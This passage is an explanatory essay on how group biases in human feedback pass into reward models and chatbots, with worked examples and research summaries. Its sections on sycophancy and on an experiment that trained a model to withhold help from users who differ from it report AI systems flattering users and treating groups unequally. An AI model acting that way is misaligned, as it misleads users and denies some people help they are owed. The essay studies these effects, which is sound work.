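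The same chatbot lost influence with Republicans when they were warned of a liberal skew and with Democrats when they were warned of a conservative one, which looks more like in-group bias than a target effect. The estimated effect was larger for Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, no participant was warned that ChatGPT was biased *towards* their own party. A Republican who learned that it leaned right might have trusted it more, or might have trusted it less because it was biased. The general warning doesn't settle this, because it was vaguer than the others and described bias as something designers try to correct.

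An annotator's rating of an answer can also differ from how much it persuaded them, and only the rating would reach a reward model. They can recognise an answer as clear, accurate and well argued without changing their mind, or be persuaded by one they found irritating. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked for one rating, of how persuasive ChatGPT had been. Participants who saw the strongest warning rated it 0.31 standard deviations lower on average than those who saw the blank screen, which would put the average warned participant below about 62% of the blank-screen group. Some of the warned participants may simply have been reporting, correctly, that they weren't persuaded.

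The conversations also differed. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and ChatGPT responded to what they wrote, so they may have rated somewhat different replies. Showing everyone the same finished answer, with a randomly chosen description of the AI that wrote it, would avoid this.

If such an experiment did find lower ratings for an AI on the other side, the effect on training would still depend on how the developer collects feedback. An annotator who compares two answers from the same chatbot is equally suspicious of both, so the suspicion may not change which one they pick. An annotator who gives a thumbs-down is judging a single answer, so suspicion of the chatbot could count against anything it writes. Suspicion would also affect comparisons if one answer sounded more partisan, or if the annotator knew that the answers came from different companies.

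### Does an AI seem to have a race?

People might attribute a race to a machine as well as a party. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026), forthcoming in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, studies AI as something that people may think of as White. Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes a project by the same two psychologists. Their survey experiments are meant to establish how far people perceive AI as White, and whether this perception is associated with trusting it, thinking it objective and accepting its decisions as fair. Seeing AI as White would matter for feedback if it also changed how people rate an answer. Comparing trust among people who do and don't see AI as White would not be enough to show this, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

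More direct evidence comes from machines with a visible race. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* describes an experiment in which customers reported higher satisfaction after dealing with a sales bot that appeared to be Black. The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on how people treat other people. Satisfaction is at least a rating, so the result is a target effect in favour of the Black bot. It gives no simple rule for applying findings about human targets to AI.

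*Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) comes closer to testing in-group bias, since it varies an AI teammate's apparent race and compares participants of different races. But participants cooperate with the AI to catch a pig in a game, which is still quite different from rating a chatbot's answer, where there is usually no face to see.

Scientific American reported in 2026 that robotics researchers often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race. It described a study by Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica Barfield in which participants chose robots for different jobs. The choices were regular enough to predict which robot participants would pick for each job, but participants explained them in terms of practicality. Annotators might sincerely give similar explanations even if the group an AI appeared to belong to had affected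 their ratings, so a developer who wants to measure that effect would do better to vary the group than to ask annotators about it.

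## By what steps do group differences in feedback become a model's behaviour?

Developers usually combine annotators' choices without recording who made each one, but differences between groups can still affect the model's behaviour. Training may lead the model to follow a majority's preference almost always. The model can also learn to treat groups differently if its input shows which group a person belongs to, and even without that information it may learn to respond to a dialect or topic associated with the group.

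### Pooling divided opinions

To link answers' scores to people's choices, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B, and rA and rB are the two answers' scores, or rewards. The expression exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Only the difference between the rewards matters, as Liu and colleagues point out, so adding 10 to both would not change the probability. The developer trains the reward model by looking for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

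Suppose 70% of annotators belong to a group that prefers A nine times in ten, and 30% belong to a group that prefers B nine times in ten. A then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. The formula gives 66% when rA − rB is 0.66, so the reward model learns that gap. That gap describes someone who mildly prefers A, although every annotator strongly prefers one or the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical" user.

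The developer trains the chatbot on these rewards, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If this training works perfectly, the odds of A against B become the original odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB) / w), where w is the weight of the penalty. A smaller weight lets the chatbot move further. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the gap of 0.66 becomes 6.6, and the multiplier is about 760 when calculated from the unrounded gap. A chatbot that originally gave A and B equally often will now give A about 760 times for every B.

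The table shows the same calculation for other mixes of the two groups, again with a weight of 0.1 and even starting odds.

| Annotators from the group that prefers A | Comparisons A wins | Trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 54% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 46% | 17% |
| 30% | 34% | 0.1% |

If a company replaced ten of its hundred annotators, and the share preferring one answer fell from 55% to 45%, its chatbot would usually give the other answer instead. Nobody reading the chatbot's answers could tell that the annotators had been almost evenly split.

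Giving the reward model each group's true rewards, instead of fitting one score to both groups, wouldn't help the minority. Someone who prefers A nine times in ten has a reward gap of 2.2, and someone who prefers B as strongly has a gap of −2.2. The average over all annotators is 0.88, which is larger than the 0.66 learned from their pooled feedback, and the odds for A would rise to about 6,600 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the imbalance persists even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because it comes from the way training maximises reward. Without any penalty, a majority of 51% would make the chatbot always give A. With a penalty weight of 1 and even odds at the start, it would give A 66% of the time, just as the annotators did, but a penalty that strong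 would also hold back everything else the developer wants the chatbot to learn.

Amplifying the majority is sometimes desirable. If a third of annotators chose the outdated answer about South Africa's president because they weren't paying attention, a chatbot that gives the current answer 99.9% of the time is better than one that copies their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this argument for noisy data. In their training data, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random error. But the training procedure treats annotators who were careless the same way as annotators who hold a different view. The 2026 paper *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* argues that the harm could accumulate in AI agents, because a reward model that guides many decisions in a row can go against the same minority's preferences each time.

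The figure of 760 to 1 is a theoretical limit. Developers can stop training early, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, according to Xiao and colleagues. If the original model gave B 99 times for every A, the same training would bring the odds to only about 8 to 1 in favour of A. A real chatbot also chooses among far more than two answers, many of which would partly satisfy both groups.

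### What the combined data conceal

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model. An annotator's political party or income is hidden context if the developer leaves it out of the data. So are the instructions for a batch of work if the developer later mixes it with other batches.

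They prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting method. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against randomly chosen alternatives, averaged over all annotators. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited data, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. No real project meets these conditions, so actual rankings may differ, but the result shows that more data alone won't solve the problem.

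A Borda count reflects which answer wins each comparison, but not how strongly people prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions, where most of the customers who give feedback come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If they make up 80% of customers and each lose 1 point of satisfaction from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10 points, including it raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Yet answers without it win 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

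The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are like random noise, with the same spread for every answer and no connection between answers. Group loyalty doesn't fit this pattern, because a Republican who rates a pro-Republican answer unusually highly will probably rate a pro-Democratic one unusually low, and may have no particular feelings about a recipe. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds that standard training can misjudge average satisfaction even under an assumption that ensures the majority's choice in each pair is the better one on average.

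Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the averages from anonymous comparisons. In the earlier example, A won 66% of comparisons because 70% of annotators strongly preferred it and 30% strongly preferred B. A would also have won 66% if every annotator had the same mild preference for it and chose it about two times in three. The records would look the same in both cases, however many comparisons the developer collected.

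Asking each annotator twice would distinguish the two populations. If each person's two choices are independent, people in the divided population will repeat their first choice 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the population where everyone has a mild preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that knowing only which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows some improvement. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using annotators' response times, which could help because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong.

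With Borda counts, the ranking of two answers can also depend on a third. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge three answers. The first group's rewards for them are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, 5. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the data, training correctly ranks the second answer highest. If it makes up 4%, training ranks the first answer above the second, because the first beats the third slightly more often than the second does. The groups' rewards are the same in both cases, and even infinite data would not correct the ranking.

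Shirali and colleagues found the same problem with real opinions. They took a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated each option's reward for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The Borda count ranked the second-least enthusiastic of the four options first, though it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. A modest change in which alternatives each option was compared with produced a different Borda winner. The data are survey responses rather than ratings of chatbot answers, and the estimated rewards depend on a model of how people choose.

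In the worst case, a model trained on people's comparisons satisfies them much less on average than the best possible model would. Gölz and colleagues measure each person's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1. Suppose each person supplies one comparison and would pick an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. By their formula, no training method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the highest possible average satisfaction. RLHF can do far worse, depending on which pairs of answers annotators see. These results come from worst cases that the researchers constructed, so they don't predict how a typical chatbot will perform.

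Drawing on voting theory, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 48 of 100 annotators are committed Democrats who rank a pro-Democratic answer first, a neutral one second and a pro-Republican one last. The other 52 rank the neutral answer first, the pro-Democratic one second and the pro-Republican one last. If everyone is honest, the neutral answer wins 76% of its comparisons and the pro-Democratic answer 74%. If the 48 pretend to like the neutral answer least, its share falls to 52% and the pro-Democratic answer comes first. This requires them to vote for the pro-Republican answer over the neutral one, so a developer who looked only at those votes might take them for Republicans.

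### When the model can see the group

A model that is given group labels can learn a different behaviour for each group, instead of treating everyone alike as in the cases so far. Who this harms depends on the task the model learns.

In the invented acceptance table, responders accepted $3 out of $10 from their own party 77.5% of the time and from the other party 52.5% of the time. We also assume that they accept $5 from anyone 95% of the time. A developer uses these data to train an AI that proposes splits and tries to keep as much money as it can. The AI has a party label, and responders treat it as they would a person with that label. The table gives the AI's average earnings from each offer.

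| AI's offer | Responder shares its label | Responder has the other label |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (keeps $7) | $7 × 0.775 = $5.43 | $7 × 0.525 = $3.68 |
| $5 (keeps $5) | $5 × 0.95 = $4.75 | $5 × 0.95 = $4.75 |

The AI therefore offers $3 to people who share its label and $5 to everyone else. Responders who were lenient towards their own side receive $2.33 on average, while those on the other side receive $4.75.

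If the developer trains the AI to copy the responders instead, it will reject 47.5% of $3 offers from the other party, compared with 22.5% from its own, so the harm falls on the other group. The training data are the same in both cases. A developer who tested only whether the AI was harsh to the out-group would catch the problem in an AI trained to copy responders but miss it in one trained to copy proposers.

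The size of the bias can also change between the feedback and the AI's behaviour. The proposer earns more by offering $3 than $5 whenever the chance of acceptance is above 67.9%, since $7 × 0.679 is about $4.75, the expected earnings from a $5 offer. If responders accepted 70% of $3 offers from their own party and 60% from the other, a bias of 10 points instead of 25, the AI would make the same offers. If those rates were 67.5% and 62.5%, it would offer everyone $5, and its offers would show no bias.

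Something similar can happen to the responder. If it accepts offers at the same rates as people do, it keeps their 25-point bias. If it always makes the more common choice, it will accept $3 from both parties, because people accepted 52.5% of the other party's $3 offers. If they had accepted only 48%, it would reject all of those offers.

Reward models can respond to explicit group labels as well. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained one on Reddit users' votes for legal advice, then had it score two copies of the same answer. It scored the copy that began "I am a woman" above the one that began "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Training on people's votes can therefore produce a model that reacts strongly to a label irrelevant to the quality of the advice. We don't know the voters' gender, so the result leaves open whether they favoured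 their own group.

### When the label is gone

Even if the labels are deleted before training, other features of the text may reveal the group. These proxies can include names, dialects and favourite topics.

In the invented table, a team of Democrats accepts 75% of $3 offers from Democrats and 55% from Republicans. Suppose the developer removes the party labels, but each offer comes with a short message, and 80% of Republicans use a certain phrase that only 20% of Democrats use. If the two parties made equally many offers, 80% of the messages with the phrase come from Republicans. The team therefore accepted 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 75% = 59% of the offers with the phrase and, by the same reasoning, 71% of those without it. A model that copies the team learns to accept offers with the phrase 12 percentage points less often than offers without it.

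Because the phrase is an imperfect guide to party, the gap between the parties shrinks from 20 points to about 7. But the model also disadvantages Democrats who use the phrase. Their acceptance rate falls from 75% to 59%, even though the annotators knew their party and were not biased against them.

Language models are good at finding such clues. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from comments they had made outside political forums. It scored 0.61 using a user's comments from one forum, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across forums, on a measure of accuracy where random guessing scores 0.5. The clues included references to Tesla and Taylor Swift. In a similar test on a debating site, users' arguments about religion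 were almost as revealing as those about politics, while arguments about sport and music revealed less.

These scores are roughly the share of correct guesses, so we can put them into the example. A model that guesses party correctly 80% of the time does as well as the phrase did and retains about 7 of the 20 points, while one that is correct 61% of the time retains only about 1. Removing labels may therefore work quite well for short, isolated texts and poorly for long conversations or for users whose history the model can see. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums, so ordinary voters would probably be harder to identify. Even a model that can infer someone's party has a reason to use it only if party, or something that goes with it, helps predict the annotators' choices.

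Researchers have studied dialect more directly than any other proxy in reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American Language (also called African American English). *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that most of the reward models it tested scored the same content differently in African American and standard English. Every model favoured African American English on some topics and standard English on others, so a developer who checked only the average over all topics could miss the differences. Deleting words distinctive of the dialect might not remove them either. Word fragments that occurred only in African American English scored higher on their own than those that occurred only in standard English, so a simple penalty on those fragments can't explain why some whole texts in the dialect scored lower.

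### When opposite biases cancel

Hiring equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can stop feedback from shifting a chatbot toward either party, but it doesn't remove any leaning the chatbot already had. If Democrats choose a pro-Democratic answer over a pro-Republican one 70% of the time, and Republicans do the reverse just as often, each answer wins half the comparisons and the reward gap is zero.

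The two biases cancel out only if they are equally strong. If the Republicans chose their own side's answer 80% of the time, the pro-Democratic answer would win 45% of the comparisons. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even odds at the start, the chatbot would then give the pro-Republican answer 88% of the time. A similar tilt could arise even if the Republicans were no more partisan than the Democrats. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotators share the same opinions but differ in how reliably their choices reflect them. If both groups were equally loyal to their parties but the Democrats worked longer shifts and clicked more carelessly, the Democrats would have less influence on the result.

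Real biases also may not be equal and opposite, so they may not cancel out. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared annotators from many groups and found a mild tendency for people to see more hate in posts about their own group than outsiders did. The tendency was not universal, and the differences were larger for some groups, such as older people and Mormons. For biases to cancel out, both groups also have to judge the same content, which they don't when users choose what to rate, as on Birdwatch.

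Balanced biases don't cancel if users' questions show which side they are on. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans each ask a chatbot their own questions, and that 70% of the time, both choose the answer that agrees with them. Across all the comparisons, neither party's answers win more often. But the questions often reveal what the person believes, so the reward model can learn that agreeing with the user wins 70% of comparisons. At a weight of 0.1 and starting from even odds, the chatbot would have no overall political leaning, but it would agree with users on each side about 4,800 times for every time it disagreed.

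Researchers call this habit of agreeing with users sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a preference for agreement can pass into the reward model and grow during training, even when the data cover both sides of an issue. They also tested several public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of these questions, the reward model scored agreeing answers higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The mistakes were about facts rather than party politics, but the mechanism needs only a question that shows what the user believes and feedback that favours agreement.

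The original model limits how much training on feedback can change its behaviour. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the change depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the original model agrees with the user. This product is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify on questions that a chatbot reliably answers correctly whatever the user suggests, and more on contested political questions.

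Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they share the user's belief or because they find the agreeing answer kinder. If shared belief matters most, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as users do when they click a thumbs-up. The researchers conjecture that chatbots trained on users' ratings become more sycophantic than those trained on independent annotators' judgements, but they haven't tested this. Researchers could test it by having users and independent annotators rate the same answers, then training one reward model on each set of ratings. If annotators mostly favour agreement because it seems kind, the two reward models should be about equally sycophantic.

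## What do trained models show of the divisions between groups?

Some researchers train copies of the same model on feedback from different groups. If everything else stays the same, any difference between the copies must come from the feedback. These experiments have found that models do pick up differences between groups of annotators, though usually small ones. Other researchers test finished models, many of which favour "us" over "them". Annotators could contribute to this favouritism, but it probably comes mostly from elsewhere, since models show it before any annotator has judged their answers.

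### One model, several groups of annotators

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety training. The researchers told it to give some answers as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the answers varied widely. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did.

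The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune seven models on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison between two groups used the same number of ratings from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers.

| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
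| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically clear, and Ali and colleagues describe them as gaps of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no tuning, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. How the researchers combined the ratings also had a larger effect than that gap. When they kept only the majority's rating of each answer, toxicity fell by just 0.158.

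Conservatives gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This could be because conservatives approved of some answers that GPT-4o-mini would rate as cold, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to give more such answers.

But the result then depends on how GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, so they could still have a political slant. Pofcher and colleagues give some reason to suspect one, because the labels GPT-4o-mini gave to comments on LGBTQ+ news in their study matched the Democratic annotator's 60% of the time and the Republican annotator's 55%. If conservatives had scored the tuned models, they might have preferred the ones trained on conservatives' ratings. The experiment is good evidence that the two groups' ratings produce different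 models, but weaker evidence that liberals' ratings produce a more emotionally aware one.

The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so their training set had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Seven models trained on ratings from the same few people can produce similar results that still reflect those people's quirks. Training models on ratings from two random halves of one group would show how much the models can differ by chance alone.

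These are annotator effects. The same data might show in-group bias if conservatives gave especially high ratings to the answers that the chatbot wrote as a Republican voter.

### Classifiers for each party

Pofcher's team also trained three classifiers, one on each political group's labels. Democrats, Republicans and independents had all labelled the same comments, so the classifiers' training data differed only in who supplied the labels. The researchers then ran the classifiers on 150,000 new comments and measured their agreement, again using Cohen's kappa.

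| Pair | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The classifiers agreed with each other more than the annotators did, probably in part because each learned from about 125 people, whose individual quirks largely averaged out. But the distance between Republicans and the rest did not shrink. It was about 0.07 or 0.08 among the annotators and 0.10 among the classifiers. The increase is weak evidence of a wider division, because about three-quarters of the new comments the classifiers rated were irrelevant to LGBTQ+ people, so the set was different and perhaps easier.

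The disagreements could matter a great deal for particular comments. One commenter wrote that having a "transphobia" was nothing to be ashamed of. The classifier trained on Republicans' labels classified this as positive towards LGBTQ+ people, and the other two classified it as negative. If a website used such a classifier to promote supportive comments, whether it promoted this one would depend on whose labels the classifier was trained on.

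### Agents that learn from play

A model can also learn a group's habits from its members' recorded choices, without anyone being asked for a judgement. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 190 White and 110 Latino Americans play a cooking game in which they earned points by making onion soup. Players could also pass onions to a second cook, who had further to walk for them, but this left them less time to make soup. In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14.

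This is a moderate difference between averages, with much overlap. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that the difference was 0.40 standard deviations and that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

The researchers trained one agent on each group's play by inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's actions to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. The reward was built from features of the game, such as whether there were onions in the player's own pot, whether there was one on the counter between the kitchens, and whether the other cook was holding one. The method gave each feature a value that would explain how the group had played. The inferred value of onions in the pot was high for both groups, but the inferred value of an onion on the shared counter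 was higher for Latino participants than for White participants.

The agent trained on Latino participants' play therefore had a stronger preference for sharing, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. This is again an annotator effect. Participants thought the second cook was another player, but it was a computer program with no ethnicity, so the agents could not have learned to treat Latino and White partners differently.

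### Do the differences spread?

If a company's annotators are mostly from one group, they might influence the model only on the subject they judged, or they might also change how it behaves on other subjects. Oliveira and colleagues tested this by giving their agents a new problem in which, at each step, an agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino participants' play donated more often.

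However, the researchers matched the two problems by hand. They treated "the other agent has an onion" in the game as corresponding to "the other agent has the resource" in the donation problem, and copied the learned value across. They also didn't check whether Latino and White people differ in how much they donate. Even in the cooking game, the difference between the human groups was statistically clear only in the first round. An agent might therefore show a group difference in situations where the people it learned from don't.

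Ali and colleagues found no sign that differences in how groups rated one trait carried over to another trait in the trained models. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness from those tuned on men's, and models tuned on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ detectably in toxicity from those tuned on conservatives'.

Two small informal experiments had similar results. One used people's preferences between chatbot answers in everyday conversations to train separate small models for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 preferences from each country. It then gave the models survey questions about political and social issues. No model was reliably closer to opinion in its own country, and all four were closest to American and British opinion. But with half a billion parameters and so little training, these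 models might not have picked up a country's values even if the preferences contained them.

The other experiment tried to create favouritism. It trained Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, to agree with users who shared its taste in fruit and to contradict those who didn't. The model learned to do this with fruit, but it did not do the same on philosophy questions when users shared or rejected its taste in films. A second version learned to withhold help from users whose taste in fruit differed from its own. It sometimes withheld help from supporters of the other political party too, but apparently only when the prompt named both parties. This conclusion is based on reading examples, not on counting them.

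It seems hard to teach a model a general habit of favouring its own side by training it on one trivial division over fruit. A broader mix of examples might work. Real feedback covers thousands of subjects, and if annotators favoured their own side in many of them, the model would not have to generalise as far.

### "We are" and "They are"

Trained models tend to favour "us" over "them", even though nobody set out to teach them this. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models each write 2,000 sentences, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". A separate model classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers call it ingroup solidarity when "we" sentences are more often positive, and outgroup hostility when "they" sentences are more often negative.

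The researchers could give 56 of the models just the two opening words to continue. Of these, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. The researchers ran the same analysis on human-written sentences from four large collections of web text that developers use to train language models. They also examined real conversations between users and chatbots. The table gives their results as odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference between "we" and "they".

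| Who wrote the sentences | "We" more positive than "they" | "They" more negative than "we" |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the web | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models, from the opening words alone | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Chatbots, in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

If 20% of "we" sentences were negative, a ratio of 1.70 would mean that 30% of "they" sentences were negative, and a ratio of 2.58 would mean that 39% were.

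The test is a crude measure of group loyalty because positive sentences about "us" often have little to do with it. Much of the web consists of organisations describing themselves, in sentences such as "We are a leading supplier of garden furniture." One of the models similarly described "us" as a group of talented young people. Hu and colleagues found similar results after accounting for sentence topics, but their measure still can't distinguish advertising from group loyalty. It works better for comparing models with their training text, since advertising affects both.

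### Could annotators have caused it?

Many of the 56 were base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage where a model learns to continue text. Nobody compares answers during pretraining and there is no reward model, so annotators' preferences can't explain why a base model writes more kindly about "us" than about "them". The training text can explain it, because it contains the same pattern at a similar strength. For 44 of the 56 models, solidarity was statistically indistinguishable from the human average, and for 42 of them hostility was too.

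People's judgements can still affect pretraining indirectly by influencing which text is included. OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. But those users were not annotators in the usual sense, and the pattern also appeared in web text that had not been selected this way.

Hu's team tested the effect of text more directly by further training three families of small models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 for solidarity and from 1.83 to 6.50 for hostility. In the earlier example, where 20% of "we" sentences were negative, the share of negative "they" sentences would rise from 31% to 62%. A version of GPT-2 trained on Republicans' tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

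The researchers then filtered the tweets before training GPT-2. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", half of the negative ones about "them", or half of both made little difference, so a model can evidently still learn most of the bias from partly filtered data. Removing all the sentences of both kinds brought the model's bias back to about its original level or below, and solidarity almost disappeared.

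This experiment also involved no annotators. The models learned to continue partisans' tweets, not to satisfy partisans' judgements. The experiment may still be relevant to the people who write example answers for chatbots to copy in early fine-tuning, since a model learns from their text in the same way. Their answers are presumably much less hostile than political tweets, so we should expect a smaller effect.

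### Before and after preference tuning

Hu and colleagues compared several base models with related versions that developers had tuned on preference data. The tuned models tended to show less solidarity and less hostility. If annotators had added to the bias, these models should have shown more of both. The researchers suggest that human feedback could help reduce a bias that comes from the training text.

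Base models and chat models needed different prompts. Base models got only the opening words. Chat models tend to give repetitive answers to such a short request, so they also got a random sentence from the web and an instruction to write a new one. The extra material might have changed the result. The prompt did make a difference for the few models that could respond to both. With the longer prompt, one became less biased on both measures, one became more biased on both, and the others changed on only one.

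A tuned model may also appear less biased because it writes blander sentences about everybody. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues that standard tuning methods may make a model's answers less representative of a population's range of views. A chatbot that has learned to be pleasant in every sentence would score well on Hu's test, but we would still know little about how it would choose between a Democrat and a Republican if it had to.

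Even a perfect comparison of a model before and after tuning would not isolate the effect of the annotators' group identity, because it would also measure the effects of everything else in the tuning, including the developer's instructions and the choice of answers to compare. The invented figures below show how many more points, out of 100, a model gives essays by Democrats than equally good essays by Republicans.

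| Model | Advantage for Democrats' essays |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10 points |
| Tuned on feedback from both parties | 4 points |
| Tuned on Democrats' feedback | 9 points |
| Tuned on Republicans' feedback | −1 point |

In the first two rows, tuning on human feedback from both parties reduces partisan bias by 6 points. Replacing a team of Democrats with a team of Republicans has a larger effect, moving the result by 10 points. This effect doesn't appear in the first two rows because the two parties' biases are in opposite directions. To find it, researchers have to tune copies of one base model on different groups' feedback, then vary the group of the people whom the model judges. Ali's team tuned the copies but didn't vary the group being judged.

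### AI agents with a group of their own

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 AI agents into two groups modelled on Tajfel's minimal groups. Each agent repeatedly split points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, arranged so that any gain for one recipient was a loss for the other. An agent with no bias should choose near the middle. When only one recipient was from the agent's own group, the agents shifted towards that recipient. The shift disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

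Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model is more easily misled by its own group. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. With no groups, models switched from the answer they had chosen alone to that wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

| How the researchers divided participants | Own group is wrong | Other group is wrong |
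|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The difference between the two columns is largest for the arbitrary blue and green groups, but in the games that people played, arbitrary groups produced much less bias than political parties did. This suggests that the models' bias did not come from anything like loyalty built up over time. It might have come from the prompt, since telling a model that it belongs to Group Blue and others belong to Group Green implies that the colours are supposed to matter.

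People are also much more easily swayed than the models. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in which people gave an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when their own group gave it and 8% when another group did. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of the effect disappeared. Averaged over the three ways of dividing participants, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 8.1% of the time and the other group's 5.6%. Neither figure was reliably different from the 6.7% when there were no groups. Of the three divisions, only the one by colour still had a small effect.

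Models that answered without reasoning were more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when one member of the other group gave the right one. They did so 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when there was no dissenter. Such a system could become more confident in a mistake because someone from another group corrected it.

### What annotators might have taught these agents

Annotators probably didn't teach this bias directly, since few are likely to have ever compared answers about Group Blue and Group Green. Wang's team argues that agents learned it from human writing, in which people constantly favour their own groups. Hu's results for base models fit this explanation, but Wang's experiment doesn't test it. Neither Wang's nor Soffer's experiment compared base models with tuned versions of the same models, so we can't tell whether or how preference tuning changed the bias.

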